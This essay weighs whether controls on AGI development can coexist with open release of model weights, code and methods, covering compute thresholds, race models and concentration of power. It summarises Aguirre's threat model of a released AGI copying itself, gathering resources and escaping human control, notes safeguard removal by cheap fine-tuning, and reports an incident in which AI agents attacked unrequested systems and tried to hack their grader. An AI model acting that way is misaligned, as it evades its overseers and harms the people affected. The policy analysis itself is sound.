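# Controlling AGI Development and Releasing AGI Work Openly: Whether Both Can Be Done

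## What AGI controls and open releases consist of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and people who expect them to succeed disagree about the terms. Some want development controls, meaning rules or agreements that limit who may build more capable AI, how fast, or under what conditions. Others want developers to release AGI work openly, so that anyone can use, study and change it. A fair number of people want both, and whether they can have both turns largely on which control and which kind of release they have in mind. (Technical control of an AI system, such as training a model to let its operators switch it off, is a separate matter. A country could have either without the other.)

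### Where AGI begins

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on automated arms production and the risks of new technology, but almost nobody noticed. A few years later, some researchers wanted a name for machines with general abilities, because "artificial intelligence" had come to include chess programs and spam filters. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed the same phrase, according to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business-news site Huxiu.

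The term AGI caught on without an agreed test for it. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) contrasts two companies' approaches. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind uses five levels to grade a system on both performance and breadth. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) draws on psychology to define AGI as matching a well-educated adult across ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and scores models with adapted human tests. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning tests, instead judges a system by how efficiently it learns new skills, given what it already knows. A system that did most paid work after enormous training, but learned each new job slowly, would meet OpenAI's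 definition and do badly on Chollet's.

Critics doubt that AGI can be defined by comparison with humans. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human thinking is not general. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ in schooling, culture and tools, and nobody has settled which tasks count or how to combine them. The second objection is the bigger problem for policy, because a regulator can work with a definition that philosophers find unsatisfactory but has to be able to tell whether a given system meets it.

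The problem became practical in September 2026. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an AGI era, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software around it and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. So even on a single test, the score depends on whether one is judging the model or the model plus its surrounding software. Reliability matters as well. Huxiu reports that Astra could work alone for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate and for 70 minutes at 80%.

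OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once had a clause that the arrival of AGI would trigger, but a fixed term has since replaced it. If two companies with that much money at stake preferred a fixed term to defining AGI, a government should expect trouble writing "AGI" into a statute. Workable rules probably have to depend on something an inspector can measure, such as the computation used to train a model or its score on a test of dangerous abilities.

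### What a developer can release

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He calls openness "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees", and notes that even the most open laboratory could be more open, for instance by putting always-on webcams and microphones in its meeting rooms.

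The dimensions of openness have different effects. Bostrom thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good in every respect, while openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could make a race between developers closer. His list does not separately include weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They are now the main subject of debate because training a leading model costs far more than most people who want to run one can afford.

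| What a developer releases | What it consists of | What a recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers the model learned in training | Run the model, copy it, train it further |
| Code | Programs for training and running the model | Repeat or adapt the training, given data and hardware |
| Data | The training material and the recipe for choosing and mixing it | Check what the model learned from; train another |
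| Methods | Papers on design and training | Build something similar at one's own expense |
| Safety techniques | Ways to test, monitor and restrain a model | Make other models safer |
| Capabilities and plans | Test results, goals, timetables | Oversee the developer, or decide how hard to race it |

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights, and gives Pythia and OLMo, two families of research models, as examples. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall between the two categories because much of their data is published, but not all. Almost no models near the frontier (the most capable models of the day) meet the open-source standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found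 that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. However, a Swiss public consortium published the weights, data and training code for a national model.

How open a release is also depends on its licence. Some developers use standard permissive terms, which let anyone modify and sell the model, while others attach conditions. Lambert lists a separate agreement for companies that serve Kimi K3 or Muse Spark Open to customers above a $20 million threshold, and a security review for the largest users of GLM-5.3. These terms presumably restrain cloud companies much more than criminals, and courts have tested few of them.

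### What a policy can control, and what for

A policy can apply at several points between the factory and the user, starting with the chip. Advanced AI chips are physical objects made by a few manufacturers, so a government can restrict their export or require data centres to report who rents them. Computing capacity is also concentrated. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's total.

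Large training runs come next. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies, such as a duty to notify the government or to pass a test. Engineers estimate the computation with a simple product:

training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The factor of six comes from the roughly two operations each weight takes per token to produce a prediction and the four or so more to correct it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model of December 2024, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token and was trained on about 22 tokens per total weight, or some 14.8 trillion tokens (Grogan 2026, *The End of the Foundation Model Era*). The formula therefore gives roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is above a threshold of 10²⁴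 but below one of 10²⁵. One weakness of the formula is that it covers only the first, broad stage of training, while developers now get much of a model's ability from later stages. Grogan notes that GPT-5 took less computation in the first stage than the weaker GPT-4.5.

A policy can also govern deployment, meaning who may use a finished model and on what terms. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers access through its own or a partner's servers, so it can screen customers, watch for abuse and withdraw a version that goes wrong, and a rule can require any of these. Rules can also govern the transfer of weights, whether by publication, sale abroad or theft. The last point of control is the publication of research. It probably lets the most through, because ideas also spread through people, and Bostrom counts the movement of staff and interns between laboratories as an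 important route.

People who favour controls want them for different reasons. Some want to give safety research and public institutions time to catch up with the technology, and would judge a control by how much time it adds. Others mainly want to keep help with cyberattacks or biological weapons away from people who would use it, and may not mind fast progress if the work stays closed. Others want to keep the option to pause, which need not slow anything today but would require governments to know who is training large models and be able to stop all of them on short notice. And some want fewer builders, because they think a small group can agree on safety more easily than a large one. Bostrom describes the underlying worry, that competitors in a close race may reject any safety method that slows them down or reduces performance.

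A control can serve one of these aims without serving the others. A closed laboratory that vets every customer does a lot to prevent misuse but nothing to gain time. Licensing only three companies reduces the number of builders, but it might speed up all three. It would also concentrate a great deal of power in a few hands, and avoiding that is a leading reason people give for wanting open models. Policymakers have to state a policy's aim before anyone can tell whether an open release would undermine it.

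### Why nobody can recall published weights

Weights are a file, and every copy works as well as the original. The developer can delete the file from its own page, but not from the machines of people who have downloaded it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, calls open-weight release one-directional because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are out. Hedlin, who favours American open-weight models, concedes that they have no "kill switch".

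A developer can easily move from restricted access to open weights, as Moonshot, a Chinese company, recently showed. It began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro through its servers on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It published them on time. If something alarming had turned up before then, Moonshot could have withheld the weights. Once they were out, it could at most publish a corrected version and hope that people adopted it.

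Besides losing the power to withdraw the model, the developer can no longer see who uses it or for what. Anyone with the hardware and skill can fine-tune it (train it further to change what it does), remove its refusals and pass the altered copy on. Tse and colleagues expect this danger at the frontier to come mostly from well-resourced groups, because the largest models need a lot of equipment. That barrier is getting lower. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it running on two high-end Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion weights, would need about seven such machines at the same storage per weight. A company or a well-funded criminal group could easily afford them, though they would be expensive for a hobbyist.

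The asymmetry gives a cautious developer a reason to wait, since a developer who waits can still release the weights later. That reason isn't decisive, because people who would have benefited from the model go without it in the meantime. Developers can't take back a published paper either, but released weights give the recipient a finished model without the cost of training it. Closed models leak too, through theft or through distillation, in which someone trains another model on the first one's outputs.

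An openly released model can also become less important over time, even though it remains available. Anyone can still download the open models of 2023, and hardly anyone worries about them. But this only applies to dangers that depend on being ahead of everyone else. If a model can really help someone make a biological weapon, that help remains just as useful once stronger models exist.

### How the dispute arose

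People argued for open AGI well before anyone had much to release. In 2008 Bill Hibbard presented a case for open-source AI at the first AGI conference, and Ben Goertzel co-founded OpenCog, an open-source project that aimed at AGI. Goertzel and Joel Pitt published an article in 2012 on nine ways to bias open-source AGI toward friendliness. Hibbard, Goertzel and Pitt saw openness itself as a safety measure, since many people would watch how the system developed.

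OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a non-profit with wealthy backers. It said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were already publishing regularly, partly because, as Bostrom explains, talented researchers want a reputation and so prefer employers who let them publish. OpenAI then gradually became less open. It released its language model GPT-2 in stages during 2019, sold access to GPT-3 from 2020 without publishing the weights, and in 2023 withheld even the size and training method of GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

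Meta, by contrast, offered the weights of LLaMA to researchers who applied for them in February 2023, and within about a week someone had shared them publicly on a file-sharing network. That July, Meta published Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model about as good at reasoning as OpenAI's o1. Its reported training cost of under $6 million, which drew much commentary, covered only the final training run of the underlying model and none of the research before it. Other Chinese developers also released strong open models, including Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and Z.AI's GLM. Mozilla found that by August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models, had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese.

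American companies have moved back and forth between open and closed models. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025 while keeping its best models closed. Meta turned to closed models and then published Muse Spark Open in October 2026. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) treats this as a reversal, but it was only partial, because Meta kept its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Companies seem to open their models when it suits their market position and close them when it doesn't, so it is risky to base a policy on a particular company staying open or closed.

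Meta's claim to the strongest American open-weight model lasted less than seven weeks, until Amazon (2026) released Ergo on 1 December. Amazon reported that Ergo scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, a programming test, against 56.6% for Muse Spark Open and 77.9% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) ranks them in the same order using a broader index of tests. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on that index with 337 points, and Ergo led the American ones with 323. The best closed model on public sale, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

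## Finding where open release defeats a control

Hibbard and Goertzel both wanted open-source AGI, but they disagreed about whether it should replace regulation. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals, list Goertzel as offering open-source development instead of regulation and Hibbard as wanting it without giving regulation up. People who think Hibbard's combination can't work usually have something like this argument in mind:

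1. A control on AGI development works by limiting who has the means to build AGI.
2. An open release gives those means to everyone.
3. Nobody can undo the release.
4. At least one recipient will not observe the control.
5. So an open release defeats the control.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold without exception. They don't, and the exceptions matter a good deal for policy.

### Testing the premises

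Many controls limit who has the means to develop AGI, as export rules on chips do and licences for developers would. A cap on the size of training runs instead limits what people do with means they already have. If inspectors can see into the data centre, the cap binds a company whether or not its rivals know the same algorithms. Chip controls are also unusually robust to open release, because chips cannot be downloaded. Anthropic relied on this in a July 2026 statement on open-weight models by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He argued that China makes too few chips to build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, whether or not Chinese developers publish their weights. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from limits on Chinese rivals, but the point about hardware does not depend on its endorsement.

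Openly releasing the weights of an AGI would let anyone with enough hardware run it without having to build their own. Other releases give people less, since training a better system still takes chips, electricity and data.

Two things make it easier to get from a strong model to a stronger one. First, distillation takes much less computation than training from scratch, and someone who holds the weights can do it without going through a supplier who might notice. Second, models now do part of the work of AI research. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) assumes that research would go ten times as fast with AI that is better than human scientists in every field as with AI that can only just automate machine-learning engineering, given the same computation. If that assumption is anywhere near right, whoever publishes the weights of a very capable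 model also gives others the means to do AI research much faster.

A release matters only if it gives people something they lacked. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the decision to release and accounts for adversaries who can find a substitute elsewhere. For example, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that when OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before release, it came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's frontier closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so the release probably gave attackers little. However, if every developer in turn reasons that its model is only slightly better than what people can already download, open models can become dangerous even though no single release adds much.

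The firmest premise is that nobody can undo a release. This matters less for early releases because, as Bostrom notes, whatever a laboratory publishes while AGI is still far off would probably have spread anyway by the time it mattered.

The more recipients there are, the more likely it is that at least one won't observe the control. Suppose that each developer has a 95% chance of complying, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them comply is then 86% with three developers and 36% with twenty. Real developers aren't independent, because a government can put pressure on all of them at once and one defection can set off others. Sotala and Yampolskiy think that even one uncooperative nation might lead to catastrophe, but how much harm a defector does depends on the control. One person who ignores a ban on making pathogens can be enough to defeat its purpose, while a hobbyist with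 no data centre makes no difference by ignoring a cap on training runs.

The argument works against releasing an AGI or anything that lets a recipient do serious harm with modest hardware. For other releases, it supports the weaker conclusion that the control will be harder to enforce or will gain less time.

### How shared methods tighten a race

A release can also undermine restraint when nobody breaks a rule, because it affects how much care developers can take without falling behind. According to Bostrom, developers differ in ability because they have different algorithms and code, and different amounts of computation and data. If everyone has the same algorithms, or even the same source code, only computation and data still separate them, so the gaps shrink and more groups come near the front.

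Bostrom illustrates part of this with a model that he calls too simple to be realistic. Suppose AGI needs several key ideas, and a group has to find all of them itself. If each researcher has about a 1% chance of finding any given idea in a year, a group of a hundred has a 63% chance. If AGI needs three ideas, the group is about 256,000 times as likely as a lone researcher to find them all in a year. If everyone publishes and only one idea is missing, the group is only about 64 times as likely to find it. Publication therefore helps small groups a great deal if the last obstacle is an idea, but much less if it is a very large data centre.

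When more groups are near the front, the leader loses two options. The first is pausing to work on safety. Part of what makes an AI system safe may depend on the details of that system, so nobody can design or test that part until the rest is nearly finished. Unless its lead is long, a developer that pauses at that point (for six months, in Bostrom's example) will fall behind someone less careful and may lose any influence over what happens next. The second option is accepting safety measures that reduce performance. If a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer far ahead can accept that for a while and use the time to find a better method or persuade others to hold back. Having more competitors also makes it more likely that at least one is willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards, and harder for all of them to agree not to.

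Recent events only partly fit this account. The leading American companies now keep most of their methods secret, yet they are still close together. On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He called this a very substantial delay, given that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A race can therefore be close without much openness, which suggests that further openness would reduce the time leaders have to pause by less than Bostrom feared, though they have only a few months to lose. One of Anthropic's main reasons for the delay was to secure its weights, so it used part of the pause to prevent an involuntary release.

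Open-weight models also limit what a pause can achieve. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that they trailed closed models by six months to a year, and by Raschka's figures for December 2026, the best were about three months behind. If all developers of closed models stopped for six months, people might well be able to download an equally good open-weight model before the pause ended. That isn't certain, because some open-weight developers improve their models by distilling closed ones, and would slow down if the closed ones stopped improving.

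### A race worked out in numbers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the worry about haste as a game in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

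A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with haste. When μ is small, even a weak team can win by skimping on safety.

The easiest case to solve is the one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. (Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the truth in 2013, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build.) All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team considers lowering its safety by a small amount ε:

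- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s × (1 − e), a difference of s × e, so it gains ε × s × e/μ.
- It might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its system is now more likely to fail by ε. This costs it ε/n.

No team wants to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost, which happens when s × e/μ = 1/n. Therefore:

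s = μ / (e × n)

chance of disaster = 1 − μ / (e × n)

This holds as long as μ is less than e × n. Otherwise the teams take full precautions, and there is no disaster. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its lead over the second team limits how safe it can be. On average, that lead shrinks as more teams join. The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(e × (n + 1)), if μ is at most e. The table gives results for μ = 1.

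| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability, e = 1 | Nobody knows any capability, e = 0.5 | Everyone knows every capability, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 91% |

Openness plausibly affects every variable in this game, though it isn't one itself. It raises the number of teams and probably lowers μ, since teams with the same algorithms differ less in capability. It may also lower enmity, because a team that expects to share in a rival's success has less reason to fear it. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries as a way to build trust. These effects can cancel out. If a release increases the number of teams from two to five, the chance of disaster stays at 50% as long as enmity falls from 1 to 0.4. If μ also halves, enmity has to fall to 0.2. So the model supports Bostrom's pessimism only if openness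 adds competitors faster than it reduces hostility, and nobody has measured either effect.

Even within the game, adding teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats a large field.

The percentages come from a simplified model and aren't forecasts. Each team chooses its safety level once and can't pause or respond when a rival cuts corners. All teams are equally hostile to one another, and there is no regulator. Precautions always slow a team down, so an outsider can't find a flaw in published code and make everyone safer at no loss of speed. The game ends when the first team finishes, so it doesn't cover what happens if the winner publishes the weights.

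### Models in which openness helps restraint

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has since dropped some of these simplifications. It lets two firms change speed at any moment, from a complete stop to a sprint, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the danger is low, they race. If it is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader can do best by pausing at some point until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can last.

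Restraint is harder in this model when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that information about rivals made things worse. The difference probably comes from timing. In their game, a team that learns a rival is close can only cut corners, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival's sprint by sprinting too, which makes sprinting less attractive. This is a reason for companies to be open about their capabilities, but not a reason to publish weights, since they can publish test results or admit inspectors instead.

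Gan goes further and finds that complete openness would end the race. In Gan's model, each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on research. It will accept another month of delay only if the month reduces the accumulated danger by at least a certain amount, which Gan calls the hurdle:

hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of laboratories and r is the monthly rate at which they discount the future. The winner's prize makes up a share π of the industry's final value, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves a laboratory's odds of winning it. With three laboratories, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3%. Under a common rule it would be only 0.25%, because the laboratories would together count all of the danger, and one of them would get the prize whatever the pace. In Gan's worked scenario, racing laboratories pass through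 the most dangerous period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while a common rule stretches it to 69 months and cuts the chance to 6%. (Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario and fitted the model to it, so only the comparison is informative.)

Now suppose that every laboratory immediately publishes its capability findings. None can get ahead, so speed no longer helps anyone win the prize. Each laboratory's research also advances the frontier for all of them, so each must account for all the danger it adds. The hurdle falls to 0.25% without any rule. In such a world, openness would have the same effect as a development control.

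Gan names three ways real releases fall short of the ideal. They come late, they omit research that laboratories keep private, and they also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out. Even a short delay matters, since at Gan's value of κ a three-month head start improves a laboratory's odds against a rival by about a quarter. The model also assumes that every laboratory fears catastrophe and estimates the danger correctly, so it doesn't cover reckless recipients.

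Companies that publish weights today usually keep the data recipe, and often a better model as well. Such releases bring in competitors but leave the publisher with a head start. In Gan's scenario, when laboratories don't share their findings, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes that since 2023 the number of organisations making open-weight models has grown faster than the number making closed ones. If Bostrom and Gan are both roughly right, today's partial openness could be worse for restraint than either secrecy or complete openness.

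### Whether a released AGI would escape every guardrail

All of this concerns the race to build AGI. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, is more worried about what would happen to a finished AGI. Aguirre (2025), in *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity*, argues in steps:

1. Once someone publishes, leaks or steals an AGI's weights, copies will spread, because the system is useful and copying is easy.
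2. Someone will remove its safeguards, because the kind of training that puts them in can also take them out. For Meta's Llama 2, this cost about $200 in server fees.
3. An AGI without safeguards would give criminals, terrorists and rogue states expertise that now belongs mostly to advanced countries.
4. An AGI can also act on its own. It could earn money, rent servers, copy itself and protect itself, much as an invasive species spreads where nothing holds it back.
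5. It would improve itself, and humans would eventually lose control of the Earth to it.

The evidence for the first two steps is strong. People made "uncensored" versions of each Llama release soon after it came out. However, Aguirre limits the claim about safeguards to AI resembling today's. Developers may find ways to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model, so that removing its safeguards would not expose that knowledge. Anthropic describes its research with AE Studio on training models in separable modules as a promising start.

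The third step depends on whether AGI helps attackers more than defenders. Aguirre thinks it does, since the United States and its allies already have good virologists and their enemies mostly don't. In July 2026, many technology companies signed an open letter taking the opposite view, that broad access favours defenders. Amodei replied that the reverse is at least as likely, especially in biology, where an attacker might adapt a virus quickly while defenders would need years to protect a population. The answer may well differ by field, since a software company can fix a flaw within days of finding it, but people can't become immune to a new virus that fast.

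The last two steps are the weakest. Aguirre expects an AGI to preserve itself and gather resources almost whatever its goals, and he calls the replacement of humans virtually inevitable once AGI is widely available. The theory, described in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, is that more resources help with nearly any goal. The survey also covers dissenters such as Blay Whitby, who argues that AGIs would have no particular motive to act against people. Copies also need hardware, which governments can regulate. Data centre operators can refuse to rent servers to customers they can't identify, although this becomes less useful as strong models come to run on a few desktop machines. Another objection is that other AI systems would keep a rogue one in check. Bostrom doubts this because systems built from the same published code may share the same flaw.

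A reader of Aguirre's essay commented that closed AGI would carry serious risks too, and this may be the best objection. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. OpenAI had control of the agents and hadn't published their weights. So keeping a system closed doesn't make it safe, though it does leave someone able to shut it down. Aguirre would probably agree, since he thinks nobody should build AGI until they can definitely keep it under control. His argument is as much against building AGI carelessly as against releasing it.

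### Which aims of control a release defeats

Publishing an AGI's weights would defeat nearly any control on AGI development. The effect of releasing work short of AGI depends on the control's purpose.

| Aim of the control | Weights well behind the frontier | Frontier weights | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain time for safety work | Leaves alone | Weakens | Weakens |
| Prevent misuse | Leaves alone, if the model is harmless | Defeats, if the model is dangerous | Weakens |
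| Keep the option to pause | Leaves alone | Weakens | Weakens |
| Keep builders few | Weakens | Defeats | Defeats |
| Keep a lead over a rival state | Leaves alone | Defeats, until the next model | Weakens |

Some controls are meant to gain time. If the delay depends on the leaders holding back voluntarily, one release of frontier weights can end it. If it depends on a cap on training computation, the cap stays in place, but people who start from a better model get further within it. Amodei's September plan for slowing AI has three steps: inspectors with employee-like access inside each company, limits that companies in democratic countries agree among themselves, and agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic could take only the first step alone. The other two need rivals to agree, and each additional group near the frontier is another party that has to agree. A release has little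 to defeat at present, because the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but, as Gan points out, sets no limit on speed.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, one malicious recipient is enough to defeat the aim of preventing misuse, and the developer can't cut off anyone who has them. But the danger depends on what the model can do, and Anthropic calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Publishing methods only weakens protection against misuse, because an attacker still has to pay for a training run.

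Governments can keep the option to pause only if they can find every large project. Writers in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey disagree about whether anyone could build AGI in secret. Some think an AGI project would be much easier to hide than a nuclear programme, while Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that advanced research tends to need large investments, which inspectors might notice. Open release makes secret development easier because it leaves a hidden project less work to do, though it doesn't make a large data centre harder to find.

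Open release unavoidably conflicts with keeping the number of AGI builders small, because openness exists largely to let more people build. Even an older model gives newcomers somewhere to start, although a shortage of chips can still keep most of them from building frontier models.

Some controls aim to keep a lead over a rival state. In May 2026 Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by acting against distillation and the evasion of export controls. An American company that published a frontier model would give away that model's lead, but not the advantage in chips needed to build the next one. Publishing a model weaker than the rival's own gives away almost none of the lead. The open models that Meta and Amazon released in the autumn of 2026 scored below Moonshot's, so China can have learned little from them about how to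 catch up.

Some controls don't depend on secrecy, such as a duty to test a model, report accidents or admit inspectors. Openness about capabilities and plans makes these easier to enforce. Bostrom adds that it would help a government that wanted to take over a leading project see when and where to step in. But openness about science and code would make a takeover harder, because it spreads the work over many groups and several countries.

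### The promise to share AGI

If openness does most of its harm late, a developer could publish freely while AGI is distant and stop when it gets close. Bostrom sees the appeal of this approach because the public gets the early benefits, and most of what the developer publishes would have leaked before the final stage anyway.

Many people want openness because they hope it will stop a small group from keeping AGI for itself. A developer that can stop publishing at the critical moment can't assure them of that, and its rivals know this too. Bostrom thinks that developers who trusted one another to share the benefits would have less reason to put speed before safety, which in Armstrong and colleagues' game means a lower value of e. But an openness policy can earn that trust only if the developer can't easily abandon it, which means the developer will still be publishing when publication is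 most dangerous.

Companies' records give rivals little reason to trust them. OpenAI began with a promise of openness and gradually became more closed. In early 2024 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would build AGI and open-source it, but by late 2026 Meta was keeping its most advanced model proprietary. Both companies may have had good reasons, but anyone who had relied on either promise would have been disappointed.

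A developer that starts closed can release its work openly later, but a promise to do so is no more binding than a promise to stay open.

Part of the difficulty comes from equating sharing AGI's benefits with sharing its weights. Bostrom lists ways for developers to tie their interests together without publishing any code, including shareholdings in one another, joint research ventures and formal pledges to collaborate, perhaps with a neutral third party to monitor progress. A court can enforce a shareholding, unlike a promise to publish. But cross-shareholdings benefit the companies and their investors, and most people own no shares in an AI company. When Elon Musk explained OpenAI's purpose in 2015, he spoke of giving AI powers to as many people as possible.

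## Weighing the case for releasing AGI work openly

Musk reasoned that if everyone has AI powers, no person or small group can have an AI "superpower". Sam Altman, his co-chair at OpenAI, made the same argument in their joint interview, which the blogger Scott Alexander discusses in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Altman wanted AI to be freely available to everyone and feared "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human".

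### Who ends up with the power

The best argument for openness is probably that people might never get power back from whoever controlled AGI. A government that no longer needed human soldiers and officials, or a company that no longer needed workers, would have much less reason to bargain with anyone.

Bostrom agrees that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AGI, but he doubts that it would spread power evenly. If everyone has the same algorithms, computing power matters more, and it mostly belongs to people, companies and states that are already rich. Some people would prefer control by these owners to control by whichever laboratory happened to make a breakthrough, but it would still fall far short of giving AI powers to everyone. Openness could even help a small group take over if AGI required only one more idea, though hardware currently looks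 scarcer than ideas.

Bostrom's other reply is about coordination. He calls a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can settle global disputes, a "singleton". A singleton could be a dictatorship or a democratic federation, so someone can oppose rule by a small group and still want one. Openness makes either kind less likely. Bostrom imagines that biotechnology reaches a point where anyone can cheaply make an organism that devastates the natural environment, while protection against it remains prohibitively expensive. If there are many independent groups, one will eventually release it, perhaps by accident or in a war. If only a few groups have advanced AI at first, they may find it easier to agree on how to prevent this.

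Having few developers does not guarantee that they will slow down. The leading developers are already few, and they have not agreed on any limit to their speed. Whether to release AGI work openly also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom notes that people who care mostly about those alive today have more reason to accept a close race, because getting any share of an enormously rich future matters far more to a person than how large that share is. People who give future generations equal weight will care more about avoiding a catastrophe, which favours having fewer developers.

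In 2015 Alexander thought Musk and Altman had their priorities wrong. He argued that governments can break up monopolies, and that a monopoly is a much smaller evil than human extinction. He is now neutral about open weights. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, he explains that he and other early critics had pictured AGI as an algorithm that anyone could run and improve. AGI turned out to need so much computation that most people who download a model can use it but can't build a better one. He also thinks open weights could determine whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

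### Scrutiny by outsiders

Musk and Altman wanted openness to spread power. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) also hoped it would produce a better-designed AGI. They cite a maxim of open-source programmers, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". A closed team rarely gets criticism as thorough as a public project does, and outside theorists can't point out flaws in a design they have never seen. Goertzel and Pitt call their view an intuition. They accept that a malicious group might copy an open project, and don't think anyone can rigorously weigh that risk against the benefit of outside criticism.

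Outsiders who can study a system can also make it more powerful, but Bostrom gives two reasons why their work might help safety more. First, developers get fairly objective feedback about what a system can do but much less about whether it is safe, so a team can fool itself about safety for longer. He compares this to the dispute over experiments that make flu viruses more transmissible, in which the researchers closest to the work disagreed with epidemiologists in a neighbouring field. Second, safety benefits everybody, including people who didn't contribute to it, so outsiders who want to help the public may put more of their effort into safety than a company would.

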